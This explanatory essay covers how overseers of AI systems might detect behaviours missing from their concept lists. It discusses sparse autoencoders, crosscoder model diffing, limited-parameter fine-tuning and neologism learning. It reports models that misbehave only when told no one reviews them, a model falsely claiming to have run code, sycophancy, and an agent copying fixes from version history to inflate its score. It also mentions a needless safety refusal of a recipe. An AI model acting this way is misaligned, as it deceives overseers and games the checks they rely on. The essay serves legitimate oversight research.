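Knab and colleagues ran a narrower check, on whether each concept was really present in the video. A language model from a different family than the one that wrote the vocabulary looked at frames from 300 stretches of video and judged which concepts they showed. Against those judgments, the concept scores for the observed frames had AUCs of only 0.53, 0.64 and 0.58 on the three data sets. One of the researchers also labelled 240 cases without seeing the scores. Against those labels, the concept scores had an AUC of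 0.75 and the language model's judgments had 0.69. Errors in the language model's judgments may therefore explain part of the poor result, though labels from one person are weak evidence. This matters for oversight because a model can use "filled mug" to make decent predictions even when its score for "filled mug" doesn't reliably indicate whether one is present.

Agreement between the groups is weak evidence that the vocabulary is sufficient. If a harm occurs in 0.5% of cases, reviewers need a random sample of about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They need about 1,200 if they recognise the harm only half the time, and no sample is large enough if nobody in the second group would recognise it.

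### Withholding a known concept

A company can test whether its procedures would detect a gap in its vocabulary by creating one. It removes a concept from the list, leaves the matching cases in the data, and runs everything else as usual. Then it checks whether anything draws attention to those cases, such as a drop in completeness, many entries under "other", or a rule search that returns no hypotheses. If nothing does, the company has little reason to think it would notice a real gap of the same size.

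Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried a version of this with sparse autoencoders in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). These networks break a model's activations (its numerical summaries of images or text) into many features without using concept labels. Only a few features are active at once. The researchers trained autoencoders on ten classes of images, then trained new ones without pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They put the tench pictures back and searched for the combination of features that best picked them out.

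The measure of success was F1, which is close to 1 only when a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In a design that limits how many features can be active together, a single feature identified tench with an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included them. When tench were left out of training, the best combination of features reached 0.80. In a design with no such limit, leaving them out lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. The best combination in this second design was usually right when it identified a tench (94% precision) but found only 61% of the tench.

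Features learned from other classes may be able to partly describe something new, but the tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the others, so a subtler class might fare worse. More worryingly for an overseer, the error for the other nine classes changed by only −0.009 to +0.012 when the tench was missing from training, so someone who checked only those classes would have seen nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fall in quality for one concept, while the others hold steady, might indicate that the concept is new. But they needed labelled pictures of tench to measure that fall, so the experiment leaves open whether anyone would have noticed the withheld class without them.

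An alarm for inputs that match no known concept may miss harmful behaviour by a language model. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial points outside the range of their real data, and only 2.2% fell within the regions they had chosen for the image classes. Excluding such points more strictly raised the error on real images from 0.041 to 0.066 in one design and from 0.019 to 0.049 in the other. They also warn that random points may be easier to exclude than inputs close to a known concept. Harmful behaviour is likely to be close to a known concept, since a reply with an unsafe dose looks much like any other medical reply.

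Withholding a concept is harder with a language-model judge. If the company deletes "sycophancy" from a rubric, the judge still knows the word from its training and may penalise flattery under "honesty". That result is useful, but it shows how the system handles a concept missing from the rubric, not one the judge lacks. The company should also remove near-synonyms from the rubric and withhold several unrelated concepts in turn. It can only withhold concepts it already has, so finding nine out of ten of them is good evidence about gaps that resemble those ten, but much weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has thought of.

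### Auditing the list

The easiest check needs only the list and a record of how often each concept applies. A concept that is present in every case, or in none, doesn't help distinguish cases, and two concepts that always agree distinguish no more cases than one would. If a list of ten yes-or-no concepts includes one that is always present and two that always agree, it can produce at most 256 descriptions instead of 1,024. The silent dimensions in Petri's default list are a practical example of this problem.

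Knab and colleagues audited their three lists of 128 concepts each and found no duplicate names and no concepts that were almost always or almost never active. They also looked for concepts that matched an activity to be predicted too closely, since a list that includes "adding coffee" will seem very complete if "add coffee" is one of those activities. One concept on the drinks list shared its wording with an activity. An automatic check for subtler overlap or ambiguity flagged 7.8% of concepts on that list, and 1.6% and 5.5% on the other two.

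A list can pass an audit and still have serious faults. An audit of names and frequencies doesn't check whether a concept detects what it is named after, so these lists passed even though their scores agreed poorly with the language model's reading of the frames. Zhang and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that stood for the first letter of a word, and only 5% of the features they picked closely matched their letter. One feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing that feature scored 0.93 on held-out words but had an F1 of only 0.55 across the model's whole vocabulary. An audit also can't reveal a harm that is missing from the list.

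Removing inactive concepts can even do damage. Knab and colleagues' procedure kept a concept only if a model confirmed it in at least two videos. That rule is sensible for forecasting actions in breakfast videos but would be risky for a list of harms. If the system is working well, "recommends an unsafe dose" should almost never be active, so an audit would mark it for deletion. Before removing an inactive concept, a company can plant a case that should trigger it. If the concept is detected, it is worth keeping, however rarely it applies. If not, the fault is in the wording or the judge, and deleting the concept would only hide it.

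## Finding behaviours that no one has named

A company can withhold or plant only concepts it already has. To find a behaviour that isn't on its list, it needs a way to produce candidates without first describing them. Hodoscope does this for agents' actions. Other methods search a model's activations, its replies, or the differences between two models. Many of them rely on sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested by leaving out pictures of tench.

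### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidates

A sparse autoencoder starts with a list of numbers x, such as a model's activations for one word or the embedding of a whole reply. It converts x into another list z, often much longer, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The rebuilt version x̂ is, apart from a constant, the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

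‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, which penalises using many features at once. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the K strongest features. A large collection of texts may cover thousands of concepts, but any one text contains only a few, so features that can rebuild each text a few at a time often correspond to concepts.

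Suppose x has only two numbers, and the network has learned three features, with directions (1, 0) for flattery, (0, 1) for medical advice and (0.7, 0.7) for flattering medical advice. If a reply has x = (2.1, 2.1), the network can rebuild x exactly from the first two features, each with a strength of 2.1, or from the third alone with a strength of 3. The strengths add up to 4.2 with the first two features and 3 with the third, so the penalty is smaller with the third. The network learned this feature without anyone labelling replies as flattering medical advice.

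The flattery feature in this example is inactive for a reply that plainly flatters, so anyone relying on it to detect flattery would miss that reply. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In their example, a feature for words that start with "s" fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead.

The features come without names. Researchers usually name one by showing a language model some texts where the feature is strong and others where it is weak, and asking what the first group has in common. To test the name, they have a language model look for the named concept in further texts and check whether its answers match the feature's values. Names produced this way include "Byzantine Empire", "meningitis symptoms" and, for news headlines, "protests or actions of dissent".

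Training the same network again from a different random start can produce a substantially different set of features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. An overseer looking for a rare harm therefore can't conclude much from failing to find a feature for it in a single run.

### Known and unknown concepts

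Sparse autoencoders have done badly at some tasks that seem ideal for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations. One covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those using the model's activations directly. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, the sparse autoencoder did worse than four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. One likely reason is that the features rebuild the activations only approximately, so some information is lost.

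In all these tasks, someone had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when studying what makes people click on a headline. A probe won't help here because it detects only the concept it was built for. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher keeps those that predict clicks. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, this approach produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using topic models did.

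Errors also matter less in this kind of search. A feature that responds to only half the headlines about protest would be a poor detector of protest, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protest attracts clicks. The researcher can then test the idea by labelling headlines directly instead of relying on the feature.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. In their example, a researcher knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. The equivalent for an overseer would be a term they understand but didn't include in their list. The argument gives less reason to expect sparse autoencoders to find behaviour for which people have no concept.

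### Unwanted preferences in human feedback

The same approach can reveal what people reward when they choose between chatbot replies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) subtract the embedding of one reply from that of the other, which gives a list of numbers describing how the replies differ. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active in each pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which it is strong. Another model applies that description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its values correlate significantly with that model's ratings. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

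They applied the method to seven collections of preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model (a network trained to predict the choices without explaining them). A few named features recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, and 84% of what the full embeddings could achieve. These shares are calculated in the same way as a completeness score, but with AUC instead of accuracy.

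One of the collections came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Their strongest preference was against refusals, which reduced a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found replies that rightly refused toxic requests, often paired with unsafe replies that users preferred. In another collection, HH-RLHF, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win.

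The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other subjects didn't drop. Inverse Constitutional AI, which recovers written principles from feedback, had missed these unsafe preferences in the same data.

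The discovery was how strongly LMArena voters preferred responses that didn't refuse toxic requests, and which votes expressed that preference. Refusing such requests was already a familiar idea, and earlier work had found that training on LMArena votes made models less safe.

A feature's name can also mislead. In a third collection, Community Alignment, replies that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Someone who read only the label might conclude instead that the raters disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

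### Comparing models with different designs

Programmers review a new version of a program by looking at the lines that changed. Model diffing applies this idea to AI. Researchers search for systematic differences between two models without naming the differences in advance. This is easiest when one model is a modified copy of the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended one form of model diffing to models built by different companies, whose activations have no common format.

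A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models, run on the same text, from a single list of features. Training favours features that the models share, because a shared feature can reduce the error for both, and this makes the crosscoder poorly suited to finding differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the features into three groups, one for each model and one shared. Each model's activations are rebuilt only from its own group and the shared group, so a feature in Llama's group can't contribute to rebuilding Qwen's activations.

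They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chat. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, they used steering, which strengthens or weakens the feature while the model writes. The table combines results from the paper and Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same two researchers.

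| Feature | Model | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen, and separately DeepSeek | makes strongly pro-government statements | discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre more truthfully |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | asserts that the US is superior | no notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |

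For the Qwen and Llama features, a language model rated replies to 30 prompts at each steering strength. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. This is good evidence that the features influence what the models write. Llama may still have a concept of Chinese Communist Party alignment, even though the crosscoder found no matching direction in its activations.

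Of the five training runs, three used different random starts with 5% of the features reserved for differences, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily have missed them.

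Most of the features assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, where the real differences were known, the new design found more of them than a standard crosscoder but generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra false alarms are worth accepting in a safety audit, and they recommend the method for a first screening, followed by further tests.

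Anthropic describes the party-alignment feature as exactly the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. That seems too strong because, according to the paper, earlier research on censorship in a DeepSeek model had led the researchers to expect the political features. The copyright feature is a better example, since they hadn't known about that difference beforehand. Even so, "refuses to reproduce copyrighted text" is an ordinary description that any auditor could have put on a list of behaviours to test for.

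Anthropic also suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before its release, but nobody has tested this. The tool would have had to compare the model with its own earlier version, and the paper reports that the new crosscoder had difficulty in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned copy. A simpler form of model diffing might have been a better choice for that update.

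### Asking a language model for the differences

An auditor without access to activations can collect two models' replies to the same prompts and ask a third model how the replies differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built such a method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model lists the differences in each pair of replies, an algorithm groups similar ones, and a language model condenses each group into a statement such as "model A gives shorter answers". The method drops a group if neither model shows the trait in at least 65% of the group's differences.

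They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. This second method passes each prompt and its reply through a separate Llama model and looks for features that are active more often in one model's replies than in the other's. Both methods used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They assessed the resulting statements by five criteria, checking accuracy and frequency on 500 further prompts.

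| Criterion | Language-model method | Sparse-autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the statement picks the right model when it applies | above 87% on two fine-tuned models, 63.4% on two versions of Gemini | above 87% and 72.3% |
| Frequency: share of prompts to which it applies | 48.4% on the fine-tuned Gemma model, similar to the other method elsewhere | 61.4% on Gemma |
| Interestingness, from 1 to 5 | averages between 1.8 and 2.7 for both methods | |
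| Abstraction, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Acceptance: share of statements that hold up on the original data | usually higher | usually lower |

Accuracy and frequency need separate scores because statements that differ widely on both can get the same combined score. An earlier measure was equivalent to f(2a − 1), where f is frequency and a is accuracy. A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

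The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their descriptions were. When a preview version of Gemini began using more tables, the language-model method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The other method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. The more abstract description is easier to put in a rubric, while the more specific one would suit an automatic text search. But some descriptions, such as "gives better replies", are too abstract to be of much use.

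The sparse autoencoder in this comparison worked from the text of the prompts and replies, whereas a crosscoder reads the activations of the models being compared. The result therefore doesn't show whether a language model could replace a crosscoder. It does suggest that an auditor who has only the text should try a language model first, because it is the simpler method.

Both methods missed Gemma's planted tendency to assume that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to eliciting it. Even on those, the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of replies, no more often than in the original model, so the prompts did not elicit the planted behaviour.

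*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of a behaviour that may appear before the behaviour itself does. It compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give each possible next word (or piece of a word) on ordinary web text, and counts which words fine-tuning most often promotes. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated passages, without ever writing it. On a model with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. The results still depended on the text used, and a multilingual collection revealed behaviours that English text had not.

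Results on planted behaviours may be too optimistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as promoting risky investments. This training left readable traces in the models' activations on the first few words of random text. An AI agent given these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so behaviours that arise in ordinary, varied training may be much harder to find.

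### Fine-tuning a few parameters

Another recent method is meant to detect behaviour that appears only in circumstances the auditor hasn't thought of. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but allow only a small, random share of its trainable parameters to change. They expect that a model will need less adjustment to display the behaviour everywhere if it already has the tendency. No model learns anything if too few parameters can change, and every model learns the behaviour if all of them can.

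Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, the researchers divide the score after training a small share of the parameters by the score after full training. A ratio near 1 means that the small share was enough. They compare this ratio across models or behaviours.

Five behaviours, including sycophancy, laziness and failing to mention risks, were first planted in copies of Qwen3 8B. Each copy misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. Ten standard ways of provoking a model failed to distinguish these copies from harmless controls. Limited fine-tuning did better, as the table shows.

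| Model and behaviour | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen3 8B, one planted behaviour each | a harmless control for each | all five distinguished with 5% of parameters |
| The same five copies | the other four behaviours, with no control model | four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour; laziness was the exception |
| Seven models from AuditBench, a set with planted behaviours | the original Qwen3 14B | all seven distinguished, most clearly with 10–20% |
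| Gemma 3 27B, expressions of distress | Qwen and OLMo models | distinguished with 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, false claims to have run code | angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs | 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the others, with 5% |

The last two examples are the most persuasive because nobody planted the behaviours. Both behaviours were already known, however, and the seven AuditBench models were chosen partly because their behaviour was clear. Kane and colleagues don't give error rates, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor also wouldn't know beforehand which share of parameters would work best.

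Limited fine-tuning needs examples of the behaviour, so the auditor has to suspect it already. The examples don't have to match it exactly. For a model with a planted opposition to AI regulation, the researchers used replies that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The method can help with behaviour that hasn't been elicited, because the auditor doesn't have to guess what triggers it, but it doesn't provide a term for the behaviour if the auditor lacks one.

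### Choices that remain with the overseer

Apart from limited fine-tuning, these methods begin without a list of behaviours, which is an advantage over a rubric. However, the overseer's choices still limit what the methods can find.

One such choice is which material to include. If both replies in every pair are polite, researchers can't learn from the feedback whether people prefer politeness, however good the autoencoder is. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding, so their features show little about what people reward in those areas.

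The choice of comparison model matters just as much. Jiralerspong and Bricken found party alignment by comparing Qwen with Llama. If they had compared Qwen with the DeepSeek model, which has a similar feature, the crosscoder might well have classed the feature as shared, and an auditor looking for differences would have ignored it. As with Hodoscope, a fault that all the models share would not show up.

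Naming the features reintroduces a vocabulary, that of the person or model that writes the labels. In the GPT-OSS comparison, the automatic label for one feature was "OpenAI", but strengthening it made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Jiralerspong and Bricken used such labels to decide which features looked concerning enough to test, so they could have passed over a harmful feature with a bland label. Movva and colleagues discard features whose descriptions don't predict their values. This protects readers from false labels, but it also removes any difference that the language model can't describe in a short phrase, and those differences are the most likely to lack an existing term.

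Someone also has to decide which differences matter. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each statement would be if true. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the statement that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" received 2.67 out of 5. A vaguer statement about counter-intuitive and potentially harmful advice received 4.33. An auditor with time for only the highest-rated statements might have skipped the plainest description of the fault. In Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues leave it to people to decide which differences matter, because many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy.

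So far, these methods have found behaviours that people could describe easily once they saw them. The methods are therefore good at finding behaviours that existing terms cover but no one had thought to list. They have had much less success with behaviours that no existing term describes, partly because their labelling steps favour familiar descriptions.

### From a difference to an entry on the list

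A discovery is useful for routine oversight only after someone has turned it into a check. Suppose a company compares its new coding agent with the old one on the same tasks, and the new one has started copying fixes from the version history.

1. **Find the difference.** The search returns 40 candidates, one of which is active in 8% of the new agent's runs and 1% of the old agent's. The company repeats the search with another random start and a different set of tasks, because a single search can miss rare features.
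2. **Name it.** A language model labels the candidate "uses `git log`". An engineer reads runs in which the feature is strong, moderate and absent, and sees that honest agents use the command too. The engineer changes the description to "takes the fix from an earlier commit".
3. **Verify it.** The company tests the description on tasks that played no part in the search. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a safeguard for this step, which is to keep all replies to the same prompt on one side of the split. Otherwise, a description that fits only one prompt could seem to hold for new data. The company also has to allow for the number of candidates. If all 40 were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about two would pass, so a cautious threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.125%. Then it removes the version history and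 runs the agent again. If the agent's success rate falls sharply, the copying mattered.
4. **Add it.** The concept is now known, so the company no longer needs the feature that led to it. It can give the description to a judge or train a probe on labelled runs, which will probably detect copying more reliably. It plants a few copied answers to confirm that the new check works, and applies the check to old runs to find out when the copying began.

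The company should also keep the candidates it rejected and the runs that produced them. A difference that looks like a harmless habit in one version may turn out to matter in the next, and the earlier runs would then show how long it had been there.

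## Whether ordinary language can describe any behaviour

Overseers could describe almost every behaviour in the earlier sections in plain words once they had seen it. This suggests an objection to worrying about vocabulary. Speakers can combine words without limit, and a language-model judge can apply any description someone writes. On this view, only closed lists are limited, and an overseer can avoid the limit by writing sentences or by telling a strong judge to flag anything a sensible person would object to.

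The objection that ordinary language can describe any behaviour holds only if every harmful behaviour has a description, someone thinks of that description or the judge supplies it, and the judge applies it correctly.

### What a description has to do

A run of an agent is a finite record, so anyone can describe it by copying it out. A useful description has to pick out a whole group of runs, including future ones, and can be very long. Ten yes-or-no concepts sort runs into up to 1,024 cells, and there are 2^1024 ways to choose which cells count as bad. Texts of n words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can express at most 50,000^n of these choices, or about 2^(15.6n), so most choices need at least 66 words. With twenty concepts, most need about 67,000 words.

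People would have no interest in nearly all of these groupings. The ones they care about tend to have short descriptions, partly because people coin words for them. But a trained network may not sort things in ways that can be described briefly in English. If it relies on a grouping that looks arbitrary, an English description may exist but be too long for any overseer to read.

Even when ordinary language can describe a behaviour, someone has to think of the description. OpenAI's staff knew the word "sycophancy", but no release check used it. Broad instructions avoid this step, and strong monitors have done well with them, which is the best evidence against the claim that vocabulary limits oversight. But the company then depends on what the monitor happens to recognise. The small model had an adequate definition and accurately described an agent's extra orders, but failed to see that they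 inflated the agent's score.

People can also describe an action without having the concept behind it. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move. Anyone can describe that move by its position on the board. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the move may have come from a general concept that people had not thought of and have yet to understand. Without that concept, people will struggle to predict similar moves.

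### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues see understanding and controlling AI as a communication problem. They assume, without trying to prove it, that some concepts belong only to people, that others belong only to machines, and that even concepts that look shared would probably differ on close inspection.

They propose coining new words, or neologisms, in both directions. A successful word is neither too specific, like a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, nor too vague, like "thing". New words also discourage wishful labelling. If researchers had given the "sentiment neuron" an invented name, readers would have been less likely to assume that it tracked what people mean by sentiment.

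A rival view is that the gap will close as models grow, since the shared area has expanded as models that could barely write a coherent paragraph gave way to models that write poems and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems that outperform people will probably widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems will do. They also mention prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes the reply, and nobody can explain why.

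This reply shows that the gap may last, but not that it must grow. A system can outperform people using only familiar concepts, as a calculator does when it multiplies two ten-digit numbers. And a prompt that works for no apparent reason may not involve a concept at all.

Whether ordinary language is enough probably depends on the kind of concept involved. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, distinguishes everyday concepts from theoretical and specialised ones. A system that can reliably pick out dogs, chairs and people may never find better features for doing so than the ones humans use. In physics, however, people have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter, though they have kept the same concept of a dog. The essay predicts that advanced systems will keep replacing theoretical concepts and will invent specialised ones for particular tasks,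 as people did for chess. It contrasts this view with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the world's structure leads almost all learners to the same concepts.

If the essay is right, overseers can be fairly hopeful about describing harms, but less so about describing the methods that cause them. Ordinary words usually cover harms because most happen to people, their property or their institutions. But a trading agent might push up prices through a pattern of orders that traders have no name for. Overseers could describe the damage as "customers paid too much", but only after customers had paid.

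Another rival view is that existing words are enough, because people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may be describable, though perhaps only in a long and cumbersome way, but they argue that communication suffers without a short word. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

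That is a good argument about convenience, but it falls well short of proving the claim in the paper's title. One of the paper's examples counts slightly against that claim. The paper explains the Dutch word *gezelligheid* as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in a social setting, which gives an English reader a fair idea of what it means.

Short terms make oversight more convenient, even when ordinary language can describe the same behaviour. A company can define "history-copying" once in ordinary words, then use the term in a rubric, a monitor's instructions and a report. If each of 30 criteria needed a 100-word description instead, a reviewer would have to keep 3,000 words in mind for every run. A language-model judge can reread that much text each time, so human reviewers need short terms more than model judges do.

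### Concepts that might be untranslatable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the possibility that some machine concepts might affect a model's behaviour but have no effective translation into human terms. They call these "alien concepts", as distinct from machine concepts that people could come to understand with effort and a good explanation.

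The Principle of Explanatory Optimism conjectures that few or no concepts vital to a model's behaviour are beyond human understanding. Its strong form states that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class, and its weak form states that they can understand most of it. The paper proposing the principle leaves the definition of the class to later work and offers no argument that either form is true. It does argue that mechanistic interpretability, which explains models by their internal causes, needs at least the weak form, because it is unclear how the research could proceed if people can't understand most of a model's concepts.

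An overseer needs more than the weak form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean a share of the variance explained, so explanations might cover 99% of the variation in a model's behaviour and still miss one rare, dangerous behaviour, just as an average completeness score can. Even the strong form assumes sufficient time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools, so it offers little assurance to a company that has to decide on a release within days.

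Evidence against the conjecture would also be hard to recognise, because someone may yet find a description for a concept that nobody has managed to describe. At most, researchers could show that a feature reliably affects behaviour and that every attempt to describe it has failed. Current search methods, such as the one by Movva and colleagues, may discard such features.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

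The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself without human supervision, so its concepts need not match those of human players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that were new to people, then tried to teach people those concepts.

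1. **Search.** They used convex optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best solution that meets given conditions, to extract directions in AlphaZero's internal representations that might stand for concepts.
2. **Test for teachability.** They kept a concept only if they could transfer it to another AI agent.
3. **Test for novelty.** They kept it only if it contained information not present in human chess games.
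4. **Teach.** They chose puzzles with solutions that illustrated each remaining concept, and presented them to four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

All four grandmasters solved such positions better after the learning phase. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and small. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Practice with this kind of puzzle may also account for part of the gain.

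The result supports the idea that a machine can have concepts that are new to people but teachable. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, because the teachability test removed candidates that another AI agent couldn't learn. It also gives no example of a harmful behaviour that people can't describe.

Chess suits this kind of teaching because a puzzle has a solution to check an answer against, whereas reviewers may disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The students were also chess champions. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people learn a concept most easily when it is just beyond what they already understand, and that champions had the best chance of knowing enough to learn AlphaZero's strategies. An ordinary reviewer might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

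The grandmasters learned from worked examples, and reviewers might learn to recognise a behaviour that nobody can yet define in the same way. An overseer could keep a set of runs that show the behaviour as a provisional entry in the vocabulary, and train reviewers on them. The company could also train a probe on the same runs before anyone could describe the behaviour in words.

### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

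A language model can also help define a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

For flattery, each training example had a prompt and two replies, one flattering and one that the model would usually give. The prompt was a question followed by a request for the new kind of answer, such as "Give me a blick answer" (the word is invented here). Training adjusted the embedding to make the flattering reply more likely and to favour it over the usual one. The researchers used 700 questions three times each and tested the result on 100 others.

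They then asked Gemma what the new word meant, although they had never given it a description. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's account began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such accounts, the researchers removed the new word from the prompt, put the description in its place and measured whether the same behaviour appeared. They scored both versions by the share of the gap closed:

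(score with the word or description − usual score) / (score of the training replies − usual score)

On a flattery scale from 1 to 10, the usual replies averaged 1.6 and the training replies 8.5, so raising the average to 5.05 would close half the gap. The table gives the results for the new word, a long description and the best of several one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

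| Behaviour trained into the word | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked about as well as the trained words, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants a model to explain an unfamiliar pattern in English. The clearest exception is the trained word for frequent use of "like". The word reproduced the behaviour fully, but its description closed only a third of the gap. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for it. The researchers had started the word's embedding from "single", so Gemma may have been describing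 the starting point instead of what training added.

The check exposed a poor description in that case, but a description can also pass for the wrong reason. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap. It was an instruction to reply often with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, with permission to refuse or misspell words. Such replies would count as wrong even if the training replies looked nothing like them. An overseer who relied on the score alone might search for gibberish and miss fluent, confident errors.

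Some of the synonyms were ordinary words with unexpected effects on models. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on one-sentence replies. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. A person might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out, but few would expect a request for an "unrivaled" answer to produce flattery. That request closed 25% of the flattery gap.

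These were requests for replies rather than instructions to a judge, but if a judge attaches similar unexpected meanings to the words in a rubric, a company could write a clear criterion and get verdicts on a slightly different one. The position paper by Hewitt and colleagues includes an early attempt to examine a model's own standard of quality. They had a Gemma model score several of its replies to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, the model scored its replies 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The model refused a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe on safety grounds.

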